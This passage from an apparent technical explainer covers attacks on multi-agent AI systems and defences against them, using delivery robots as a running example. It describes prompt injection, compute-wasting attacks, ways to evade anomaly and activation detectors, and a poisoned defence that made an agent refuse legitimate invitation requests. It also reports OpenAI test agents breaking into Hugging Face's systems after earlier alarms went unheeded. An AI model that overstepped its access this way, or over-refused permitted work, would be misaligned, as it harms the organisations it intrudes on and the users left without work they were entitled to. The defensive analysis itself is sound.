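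Long waits can also use up a machine's resources. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of power and then blocked traffic.

### Exhausted context and compute

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Nakamura and colleagues tried to overfill this window in Terrarium's meeting-scheduling test. The attack caused an error in the connection to the model in all 30 runs.

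Nakamura and colleagues say that such attacks cost "only a fraction" of what the agents spend on the task, and that the cost falls as more agents take part, but they give no figures. The likely reason is that the agents share message boards. If an attacker posts a message of $L$ tokens and $n$ agents each read it on $r$ turns, the team processes $nrL$ tokens. With nine readers and five turns, it processes 45 tokens for every one the attacker wrote.

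Nakamura and colleagues counted errors but did not record how long the agents were out of action, so the 100 per cent success rate does not measure how much service the team lost. An agent that discarded old messages when its window filled up might avoid the error but forget what the others had agreed.

Laws and colleagues measured the damage in more detail. They tested four ways in which one malicious agent could waste a team's time and money. Without an attack, a team running on gpt-6.1-sol took 45 seconds and about three steps per task, read 24,440 tokens and gave the right answer 91 per cent of the time. The table shows what happened when a task reached the attacker, with time, tokens and steps as multiples of normal:

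| What the malicious agent did | Time | Input tokens | Steps | Right answers | Service left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave each task to the least capable agent | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 74% | 30% |
| Kept asking for the task back | 2.4 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 82% | 38% |
| Padded the task with long text | 1.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 84% | 71% |
| Declared itself the coordinator | 2.7 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 79% | 32% |

The last column shows service, measured as the number of right answers per minute as a share of normal, assuming that the team handles one task at a time. All the agents were running throughout, but in the first row accuracy falls to 81 per cent of normal and each task takes 2.7 times as long, which reduces service to 30 per cent.

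Laws and colleagues do not report how much work each attack takes for the attacker, but the design of each attack gives a rough estimate. Choosing the least capable agent takes one decision each time a task arrives. Padding also takes little work, because the attacker adds the text once and every later agent has to read it. Padding added about 164,000 input tokens per task, while the team's output tokens fell slightly. The other two attacks take more work, because the task keeps returning to the attacker. They lengthened a task to about 36 steps, and the attacker probably had to handle around half of them.

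The attacks also slowed teams running on Qwen3.8-27B, by factors of 1.4 to 3.2. Padding increased their input tokens by only 50 per cent, because the researchers had to shorten it to fit a smaller context window. The attacks did not always reduce accuracy. The Qwen agents normally solved 38 per cent of tasks, but 43 per cent when the attacker kept choosing the least capable agent. Laws and colleagues think the extra steps gave the agents more chances to share facts.

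Attackers can also waste compute from outside the team, through the tools that agents use. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an automated method for modifying a tool so that an agent has to call it repeatedly. This increased the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent still completed the task correctly, so a company that checked only the answers would miss the attack until it saw the bill. The tests used a simulated environment with one tool per task, so costs in a working product could be quite different.

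*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that waste adds up across a team of agents and is harder to trace because they share the workload. The five delivery robots are less exposed to these attacks because their reports contain only a street and a time, but their batteries are an easier target.

### Spare robots and shared failures

The usual protection against breakdowns is to have more machines than the job requires. Suppose each robot works 99 per cent of the time and their failures are independent. If a job needs all five robots, the team can do it with probability

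$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951$$

If any one of three robots can do the job, the team fails only when all three are down, so the probability is

$$1 - 0.01^3 = 0.999999$$

The first team is out of action for about 18 days a year, and the second for about half a minute.

The second figure is almost certainly too optimistic, because the robots share a policy. If a tenth of each robot's downtime comes from faults in that policy which stop every robot at once, those faults alone disable the team 0.1 per cent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Adding robots with the same policy would not reduce that downtime. For the job that needs all five robots, shared faults slightly raise availability, from 95.1 to about 95.5 per cent, because that team stops whenever any robot does and loses less time if the failures coincide.

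Large simultaneous failures happen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in one evening, some with passengers inside. The police's preliminary explanation was a "system malfunction". They did not say which part of the system had failed, so a learned policy may not have been involved, but it is very unlikely that so many robotaxis broke down independently in one evening.

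Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a language model make the same mistakes. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.70, where 0 is what independent agents would show and 1 means that they always err together. When $N$ agents have correlation $\rho$, combining their answers is worth only as much as combining those of

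$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4. As $N$ grows, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, which is also about 1.4, so a thousand copies would be hardly better than ten. Together, the ten agents chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone, a difference within the margin of error.

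Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards preferred answers. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Using different models helps, but perhaps not much. Across four small models from different developers, Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. A company that buys its spare agent from another supplier may therefore get little independence.

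How much of this shared failure comes from similar training is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may fail together because some questions are hard, so any estimate depends on how often one would expect independent models to fail together. A company that relies on backup models loses its service whatever the cause, but the cause matters when it chooses a remedy, since a second model will not help on a street that no model can handle.

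Correlation has a large effect on outages too. If each of two robots is down with probability $p$, the chance that both are down is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is 0.01 per cent for independent robots and 0.70 per cent for robots with a correlation of 0.7, seventy times as much. The correlation of 0.7 comes from question answering and may be quite wrong for street robots. The calculation also covers only robots that stop. Byzantine robots, which may keep running and give false information, need further protection.

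### A defence that learned to refuse

Like the poisoned log that makes the robots hesitate at every junction, a defence that learns from attacks can leave agents running but useless.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which protects language-model agents against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a message or web page. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If the model judges that it did, SED writes a general rule against the harmful action and applies the rule to later tasks.

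The researchers used a simulated version of Slack, an office chat program. The attacker hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent, which ran on a Nemotron model, obeyed. SED correctly classified this as harmful. But the rule SED learned was too broad, so the agent began to refuse when its own user asked it to add or invite people.

Noor and Jiang measured the loss of legitimate work on five membership and invitation tasks, each repeated ten times. With a version of SED that had learned from a different attack, the agent completed all 50 attempts. After the single harmful episode, it completed 18, so the rule blocked 64 per cent of attempts. In a second batch, the agent completed 52 per cent of its attempts. The size of the loss is uncertain because both batches used the same five tasks, but the agent failed to complete at least one task in every repetition.

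The agent still completed every attempt at four unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 trials. If the company had judged SED only by the attacks it stopped, it would have found nothing wrong. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that security measures can make a system less useful, and here the attacker caused the defence to add such a measure. The total loss depends on how much of the agent's work involves invitations. If they made up 5 per cent of it, blocking 64 per cent of them would reduce overall service by about 3 per cent, although a new employee waiting to join a channel might lose a day.

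The attack took few harmful episodes, because further ones did not broaden the rule. Ordinary use raised the success rate to between 60 and 65 per cent, but the researchers never saw SED delete the rule. The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 resisted the injections, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. The attack also worked on gpt-oss-120b, though less consistently.

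Five more direct attacks on SED's integrity failed. Noor and Jiang tried to get their own instructions copied into a rule, to bury a useful rule under other memories, and to make SED merge several rules into an unsafe one. They also planted false evidence of harm and split a harmful action into innocent-looking steps. Some of these tests were small. The false evidence failed in all ten cases, but an attack that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time. They tried the split action in only three cases, so its failure in all three is weak evidence that it never works.

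SED can also learn a bad rule with no attacker present. In separate tests, it sometimes judged legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

They tried two ways to keep new rules narrow. One gave SED a similar but legitimate request to compare with the attack. The other tested each proposed rule on eight invented legitimate requests, and narrowed it if it was too broad:

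| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, with no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate request for comparison | 82% | 72% |
| With a test of each new rule | 88% | 60% |

Both remedies preserved the protection against the original attack, but neither restored all the lost work. In some cases the agent still refused a legitimate request because it closely resembled the attack, even though SED had written a rule that explicitly allowed the user's own requests.

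## Detecting attacks

A detector needs something to compare an agent with, and each kind of comparison misses different attacks. The courier company can compare a policy file with a signed original, an action with a written rule, this week's trips with a statistical model of normal trips, or one robot's report with another's.

### Signed originals

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one weight in the policy produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same hash. Each morning the depot can compute the hash of the new policy, $H(\theta)$, and sign it with a private key. The robots hash the file they downloaded and compare the result with the signed hash. Without the signature, an attacker who replaced the file could replace the hash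 as well.

This check almost never misses a change, but it covers only changes made after signing, so it does not help against poisoned logs. If each robot signs its records as it writes them, the company can also detect changes made on the way to training. A robot will still sign a false record if somebody has tampered with its camera.

Signatures can also protect a job that passes through several agents. For their delegation experiments, Laws and colleagues designed a protocol in which each message $m_i$ contains the hash of the one before it, and the sender signs the whole:

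$$m_i = (\text{task}, \text{time}, \text{work done}, \text{work left}, \dots, H(m_{i-1})), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{Sign}_i(H(m_i))$$

If an agent alters, removes or reorders an earlier message, the hashes no longer match those that honest agents signed. Checking the whole chain at every step took negligible time compared with running the language models.

A broken link doesn't always show which agent is at fault. When one agent complains that another sent it a bad signature, either the complaint is true or the receiver is lying, so the protocol assigns blame to both. Contradictions are better evidence, because an agent that signs two different messages for the same step of the same task is provably dishonest. A similar rule would expose a Byzantine robot that sends its neighbours contradictory reports, but only if both reports reach the same auditor.

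The protocol also assumes that honest agents always receive each other's messages. If a task misses its deadline, the auditor blames the last agent known to have sent it and the agent that should have received it. On a street with poor radio reception, the auditor might therefore blame two honest robots for a lost message.

### Written rules

Under the same protocol, only agents on the user's list may work on a task, they must finish before a deadline, the steps must be in order, and no agent may accept the same step twice. The last rule stops an attacker from replaying an old message with a valid signature. For the robots, the company might add rules that a report about a street must come from a robot within 50 metres of it, and that no robot can travel faster than 6 kilometres an hour.

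Rules need no training data and are easy to explain to whoever receives the alarm. They also remain valid after the nightly retraining if they describe permissions or physical limits rather than the robots' habits. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. These rules don't detect the rival's staff walking down Mill Street in threes, or an agent that gives a wrong answer on time.

In the tests by Laws and colleagues, the signatures and rules caught four of the 13 attacks while they were happening. In those four, the malicious agent rewrote the task, altered the record of completed work, padded the task with long text or declared itself the coordinator. Each changed something another party had already signed. The other nine attacks complied with the protocol.

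### The cumulative-sum test

An anomaly detector flags behaviour that would be unusual in normal operation. The earlier sample sizes for detecting a change in the detour rate assumed the company knew which trips to examine, but in practice it doesn't know when an attack will start.

The cumulative-sum test deals with this. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a version of it to detect attacks on chatbots that are spread over several messages. The paper traces the test to a 1954 paper by Page and credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that it has the shortest possible detection delay for a given false-alarm rate.

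Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of an observation $x$ in normal operation and $p_1(x)$ its probability under attack. The test starts with $S_0 = 0$ and updates a running score after each observation:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log \frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose an attack would double the detour rate from 10 to 20 per cent. With natural logarithms, each detour adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$ to the score, and each trip without one subtracts 0.12, because $\ln(0.8/0.9) = -0.12$. With a threshold of 3, a run of trips might look like this:

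| Trip | Detour? | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | No | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Yes | +0.69 | 1.27 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.69 | 1.96 |
| 6 | No | −0.12 | 1.84 |
| 7 | Yes | +0.69 | 2.54 |
| 8 | Yes | +0.69 | 3.23 (alarm) |

On the first trip the score would have fallen to −0.12, but the test resets it to 0. This keeps a long period of good behaviour from hiding a later attack. Without the reset, 3,000 normal trips would reduce the score to about −110, and an attack would have to continue for about 2,500 trips to bring it back to 0.

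A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Standard approximations give the average number of trips before a false alarm and the average number needed to detect an attack:

$$T_{\text{false}} \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D(p_0 \,\|\, p_1)}, \qquad T_{\text{delay}} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.0367 in the first formula and 0.0444 in the second. At 100 trips a day:

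| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 440 trips (4 days) | 46 trips (half a day) |
| 5 | 3,900 trips (39 days) | 90 trips (just under a day) |
| 7 | 29,700 trips (10 months) | 135 trips (a day and a third) |

The approximations somewhat understate both times. Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 is still worthwhile for the company, because it makes false alarms nearly 70 times rarer and only triples the delay.

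The company needs to know roughly what an attack would look like, because the formula contains $p_1$. *SafeDream* avoids this by giving each message a risk score, converting it to log-odds and subtracting the average for harmless conversations. In the original test, normal observations lower the score on average, but here their average effect is zero, so the score can slowly rise to the threshold by chance. This hardly matters in a conversation of ten messages but would be a problem for a fleet that the company monitors all year. The proof that the original test is optimal also doesn't automatically apply to this version.

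When a score falls just below the threshold, *SafeDream* also runs an analysis that takes more compute before deciding. The courier company could similarly send another robot past Mill Street when the score gets close to the threshold.

### Agents that change their own normal behaviour

The test assumes that $p_0$ stays the same, but a learning agent changes its behaviour every time it learns. If the robots learn in nightly training that Church Lane is faster at lunchtime, they will start taking what look like detours, and the detector will raise an alarm because the policy has improved.

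If the company updates its definition of normal to remedy this, an attacker can avoid detection by making changes slowly. Suppose the company compares each day's detour rate with the average for the previous 30 days, and an attacker raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points a day. The average reflects the rate about 15 days earlier, so the current rate is never more than 3.1 points above it. After 100 days, the detour rate has still risen from 10 to 30 per cent.

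The company could keep a second baseline from a date when it trusted the policy. It could also run the old and new policies on the same recorded observations every morning and list the situations in which they choose differently. Because the observations are the same, roadworks or the school term can't be the cause of a difference. Somebody still has to judge whether a difference comes from an improvement or from poisoning.

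### Reports from other agents

If one robot reports that Mill Street is blocked and another drives down it a minute later, the company has a reason to check the first robot. *BARD-MARL* (2026) applies this approach to traffic lights in a simulated town, where a learning agent controls the signals at each junction and uses information from its neighbours. Some agents secretly misbehave, for example by always choosing the same signal, acting on inverted observations or coordinating their signals with one another. After a run, the detector uses every agent's observations, actions and rewards to give each one a suspicion score. It can also use the learned communication pattern between agents, when that is available. Because the detector needs the record of a whole run, it can identify a bad agent only after traffic has been disrupted.

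In groups of language-model agents, normal behaviour depends on the task they are discussing, so a fixed baseline may be of little use. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead compares each agent with the rest of the group. It converts each agent's writing into a vector, averages the vectors to get the current theme of the conversation, and measures each agent's distance from that average.

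How well this works depends heavily on the number of attackers. Suppose four of the five robots are honest and report much the same thing, while a liar's report is a distance $d$ away. The average is then $0.8d$ from the liar's report and $0.2d$ from the honest ones. With two liars who agree, those distances become $0.6d$ and $0.4d$. With three, the honest reports are farther from the average, so the honest robots look more suspicious.

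Honest agents can also outvote a correct answer, because copies of the same policy tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues warn that agents with the same sources may also agree without providing independent evidence, and that an observer who sees only one agent or one link may miss an attack spread across several. A central observer sees more, which reduces privacy.

### Few attacks and many alarms

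As with membership inference, a low base rate limits how much an alarm can tell the company. Suppose 10 of 10,000 trips are manipulated, and the detector catches 90 per cent of manipulated trips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It will flag about 9 manipulated trips and 100 clean ones:

$$\Pr[\text{manipulated} \mid \text{alarm}] = \frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} \approx \frac{9}{109} \approx 8\%$$

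Catching all ten manipulated trips would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 9 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent, so the company should usually work on false alarms first.

The company could also check each flagged trip against the customer's delivery record. If this second check catches 90 per cent of manipulated trips, wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones and errs independently of the first, about 8 real alarms and 5 false ones will remain of the original 109. Whether the company needs the second check depends on how many alarms it has to investigate. At 100 trips a day, the first check would raise about one alarm a day, which one employee could easily investigate. At 100,000 trips a day, it would raise more than a thousand.

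Published detection rates are hard to interpret without this calculation. Laws and colleagues gave the attacks that complied with their protocol to a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, which read a summary of each step and named the malicious agent. Together, this auditor and the signature checks included the right agent among those blamed in 98 per cent of cases. The lowest rates were 83 per cent, for false intermediate results, and 92 per cent, for attacks that always chose the least capable agent. Average precision was lower, at 83 per cent, only because the signature checks blame two agents at a time.

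These are very good results for identifying a culprit, but they do not measure detection. The instructions stated that exactly one agent was malicious and required the auditor to name somebody. Every run the auditor read had been attacked, so there is no false-alarm rate. If a company used these instructions on every task and one task in 1,000 was attacked, at least 999 of every 1,000 accusations would be false. Laws and colleagues intend the auditor for cases where a user already suspects that something has gone wrong.

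The wording of the instructions also mattered. On seven of the attacks, the auditor averaged 96 per cent, while a version asked which agent had made a mistake averaged 64 per cent. The difference was largest for the theft of one agent's memories, where the auditor scored 100 per cent and the other version 14 per cent. This makes sense, because a thief may steal memories without making a mistake in the task.

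*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector called AcMAS that examines activations, the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. It flags agents whose activations differ from a normal pattern. In groups of 8 to 80 agents, with up to 40 per cent under attack, it achieved F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct.) Unlike the delegation auditor, AcMAS has to distinguish honest agents from malicious ones without knowing how many there are.

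But attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If one agent in five is malicious, the detector catches 95 per cent of them and 95 per cent of its alarms are correct, then it flags 1.25 per cent of honest agents. If only one agent in 1,000 were malicious, about 7 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AcMAS also needs access to the models' activations, which a company doesn't have when another organisation runs the agents.

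### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to avoid it. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a detector for groups of language-model agents that learns without examples of attacks. To test it against evasion, the researchers gave malicious agents the correct answer to a question and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong answer. The detector still distinguished them well from honest agents. However, the researchers call this adaptive strategy simple, and the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

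The same work points out that detectors trained on labelled attacks tend to give too much weight to obvious misbehaviour, so one attacker can behave blatantly to draw attention away from a subtler partner. Results may also fail to carry over to another type of system. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) reproduced BlindGuard in a group of agents that recommend products and found that BlindGuard only moderately reduced contamination on the users' side in most settings.

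*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies agents that share their models' internal numerical states directly, without turning them into text. It tested a simple filter that rejected agents whose numbers were unusually large or small. The filter missed the malicious agent in all 65 test cases for each of three attacks designed to keep the numbers at a normal size. The best simple statistic the paper tried caught 35 per cent of malicious agents at a threshold that also flagged 5 per cent of honest ones.

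A detector trained to recognise malicious agents raised the number of exactly correct answers from 8 to 11 out of 65 when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker optimised against it, the detector rejected none of the 65 malicious agents, and the group got 6 answers right, compared with 7 when the researchers discarded agents at random. The paper concludes that a defence against someone who substitutes data in transit should rely on protecting the transmission, as signatures do.

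An attacker can also adapt by choosing when to strike. In the example with a threshold of 3, the score rises by an average of 0.044 on a trip with the attack on and falls by an average of 0.037 on a trip with it off. If the attacker strikes on fewer than about 45 per cent of trips, mixed evenly with normal ones, the score tends to fall, and only a run of detours that is unlucky for the attacker will raise an alarm. However, the attacker then does less than half as much damage as by striking on every trip.

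*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who sits between an agent and its environment and switches the attack on and off. Its test takes its name from the Bellman equation. If $Q(o,a)$ is the total future reward that an agent expects after action $a$, then for a fully trained agent

$$Q(o,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a')\right]$$

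where $r$ is the immediate reward, $o'$ is the next observation and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A robot that expects to need six minutes to reach the station should expect to need about five a minute later. If such predictions keep being wrong in the same direction, somebody may be interfering with what the robot observes. The paper proves that a slightly modified version of its test will detect even an intermittent attack with high probability, but only if the agent has an information advantage over the attacker. The guarantee is also for the long run and puts no limit on how long detection takes.

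### From intrusion to attribution

An alarm is useful only once somebody understands it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
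| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents and informs Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement | 10 |

The victim therefore announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, supports the dates of the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found from the agents' messages and transcripts that the attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. METR's remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, so the dates of the alert and the attribution rest on OpenAI's account.

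The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the test runs within six hours. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Neither company could have established the link so quickly without the other's evidence.

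OpenAI had also received earlier alarms. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to a security test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert led them to discover that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI now acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

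## Preventing attacks

OpenAI's first alarm came two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the staff on call had to interpret it, and they let the test continue. A preventive measure has to work even if nobody notices the attack. It can remove the attacker's access, so that a false report never reaches the robots, or remove the effect of that access, so that a false report changes nothing important.

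### Identities and permissions

The company can give each robot its own secret key and have the robots reject any report that lacks a valid signature. This stops a rival from faking reports with a radio transmitter, but not with a stolen robot, which still has its key.

Least privilege limits what the thief can do next. Under this principle, every person, program and machine gets only the permissions it needs for its job. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe it as part of a wider shift in computer security, from removing malicious software after the fact to refusing access by default. They want designers to build the same restrictions into groups of agents from the start. For the courier company, the permissions might look like this:

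| Who | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot | The current policy and the other robots' reports | Its own logs and reports |
| Training server | All the logs | The draft policy |
| Signing computer | The draft policy and its test results | The released policy |
| Contractor | The training code | Nothing, until an employee approves a proposed change |

With these permissions, someone who steals one robot can add false records under that robot's name but cannot change the other robots' records, the training code or the released policy. If the company also caps the number of records it accepts from each robot, the thief controls at most a fifth of the logs. Many poisoning attacks need far less than that, so permissions alone do not make the training safe.

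Permissions are harder to contain when agents pass work to one another, because hostile text can travel through honest agents to one with the permission the attacker needs, without any agent exceeding its own permissions. The damage therefore depends on the permissions of every agent the attacker can influence, directly or through other agents.

Suppose the company uses a language model as an office assistant, which reads customers' emails and can change delivery addresses. Anyone who can email the company may then be able to change an address. The company could remove this permission, but then the assistant could not do its job. The risk grows if one agent summarises the emails for another, because the summary may omit who suggested the new address. Yang and colleagues warn that a series of individually valid exchanges can still end in an unsafe action if information about origin or purpose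 gets lost on the way.

### Separating untrusted text from decisions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, changes the system around the model so that security does not depend on the model recognising an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, traces it to Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models, only one of which reads untrusted text, and to information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s and restricts where data can go.

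Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send tomorrow's route plan to the address in Priya's last email. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address and sends the route plan there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which extracts it.
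4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The route plan has such labels too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules.

Suppose an attacker has hidden text in the email that instructs the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. The planning model never receives this text, so it cannot add that step to the program. The text may still manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong address.

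A wrong address is still dangerous, because the program might send the route plan to the attacker. Using two models does not prevent this, but the labels do. If the route plan's label allows only employees to read it, the interpreter will not send it to an outside address.

CaMeL restricts what the system does with data but does not verify that the data are true, so an attacker can still choose a wrong value that the rules allow, such as the address of a different employee. If the task is to extract a delivery time, a hidden instruction could change 3 p.m. to 5 p.m. without breaking any rule about who may read what.

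The design also makes some legitimate tasks difficult. If an employee says "do whatever Priya asks in her email", the planning model cannot plan the task because the steps are in the email, which it is not allowed to read.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this approach with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer. If the sandbox permits email, an attacker can still get the assistant to send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the contents came from. However, CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* explains that features such as error handling make it hard to guarantee where information flows. For example, a program that stops with an error only when a secret answer is "yes" reveals the answer without sending it. One remedy is to build the labels into the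 programming language, so the computer can reject an unsafe program before running it.

### Changes of limited size

A robot cannot quarantine its camera images in this way, because its policy needs them to choose a route. The company can instead try to make the policy choose the same action for every image that is close to the original. Robust training looks for weights that do well even after the worst small change:

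$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\left[\max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j} L\big(\theta,\, o + \delta,\, a\big)\right]$$

Here $o$ is an image, $a$ is the right action and $L$ measures the policy's error. The change $\delta$ can alter each pixel $j$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Before each update of the weights, the training program searches for the change that most increases the current policy's error, so the attacks change as the policy improves.

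Training on a fixed list of attacks tends to fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) draws this lesson from earlier work on image models. It reports that, among methods that train on attacks, only those that search for new attacks during training have produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of change to the input that the search covered.

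The search may still miss the worst change. A certificate goes further by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision. Take the earlier example of a score that is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with weights $w_j$ of plus or minus 0.01. If the robot turns left whenever the score $s$ is positive, no change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel can alter its decision as long as

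$$|s| > \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

The absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 can move the score by at most 1. If the score is 1.5, the robot will turn left whatever the attacker does within that limit.

A neural network is not a simple weighted sum, but the earlier method of adding random noise and combining the model's answers can provide a certificate for it. In this version, called randomised smoothing, the robot takes the most common action. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, and the winning action has probability $p > 0.5$. Then no change to the image with a total length below

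$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the robot has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.23. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 1, which this certificate does not cover. Covering it at the same $p$ would require raising $\sigma$ to about 0.43. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that much noise would obscure most of the street in the policy's input. Robust training and certificates of this kind also don't help much against a cardboard box, which changes part of the image by far more than the limit.

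The company can also certify the robot's decisions against a limited number of false training records. Suppose it sorts the logs into 25 parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate policy on each part and lets the 25 policies vote at every junction. Each false record added affects only one policy. If 18 policies vote for left and 7 for right, five false records can at worst change the vote to 13 to 12, so the robot will still turn left.

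Six false records might be enough to change the decision, and an attacker with 250 false records could reach all 25 policies. Each policy also learns from only a twenty-fifth of the data, which may make it worse at ordinary deliveries. Every policy must start from weights that the attacker has not influenced, so the company cannot start from yesterday's shared policy.

### Averages that a liar cannot move far

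Suppose the five robots drive down Mill Street and report delays of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 100 minutes. The mean is 28. If the depot drops the highest and lowest reports, the mean of the other three is

$$\frac{10 + 11 + 10}{3} \approx 10.3$$

If the last robot is lying, it gains nothing by changing its report from 100 minutes to 1,000, because the depot would drop either report. It can move the result only between 9.7 and 10.3, whatever number it reports.

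The depot can compute a trimmed mean by dropping the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest reports and averaging the rest. If no more than $f$ robots lie, the result always stays within the range of the honest reports. A false report above every honest one could survive trimming only if the $f$ reports dropped above it were also false, which would require $f + 1$ liars. The depot needs at least $2f + 1$ reports so that one is left after trimming.

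The depot has to choose $f$ without knowing how many robots are lying. If a second robot also reports 100 minutes, the reports are 10, 11, 9, 100 and 100, and dropping one from each end now gives a mean of 40.3. Dropping two from each end gives 11, but discards more useful information when no robot is lying. A report of 100 minutes may also be true, if only that robot has passed since a crash, so the depot should combine only reports about the same street at the same time.

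### Agreement without signatures

The trimmed mean works only if somebody trustworthy collects the reports. If the robots have to agree among themselves on whether Mill Street is closed, a Byzantine robot can tell them different things. A classic result in distributed computing is that, without signatures, $n$ robots can be sure of reaching agreement despite $f$ Byzantine ones only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

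Three robots cannot tolerate one liar. Suppose robot A tells B and C whether the street is open or closed, and B and C compare what they heard. The honest robots must reach the same decision, and if A is honest, they must follow its announcement.

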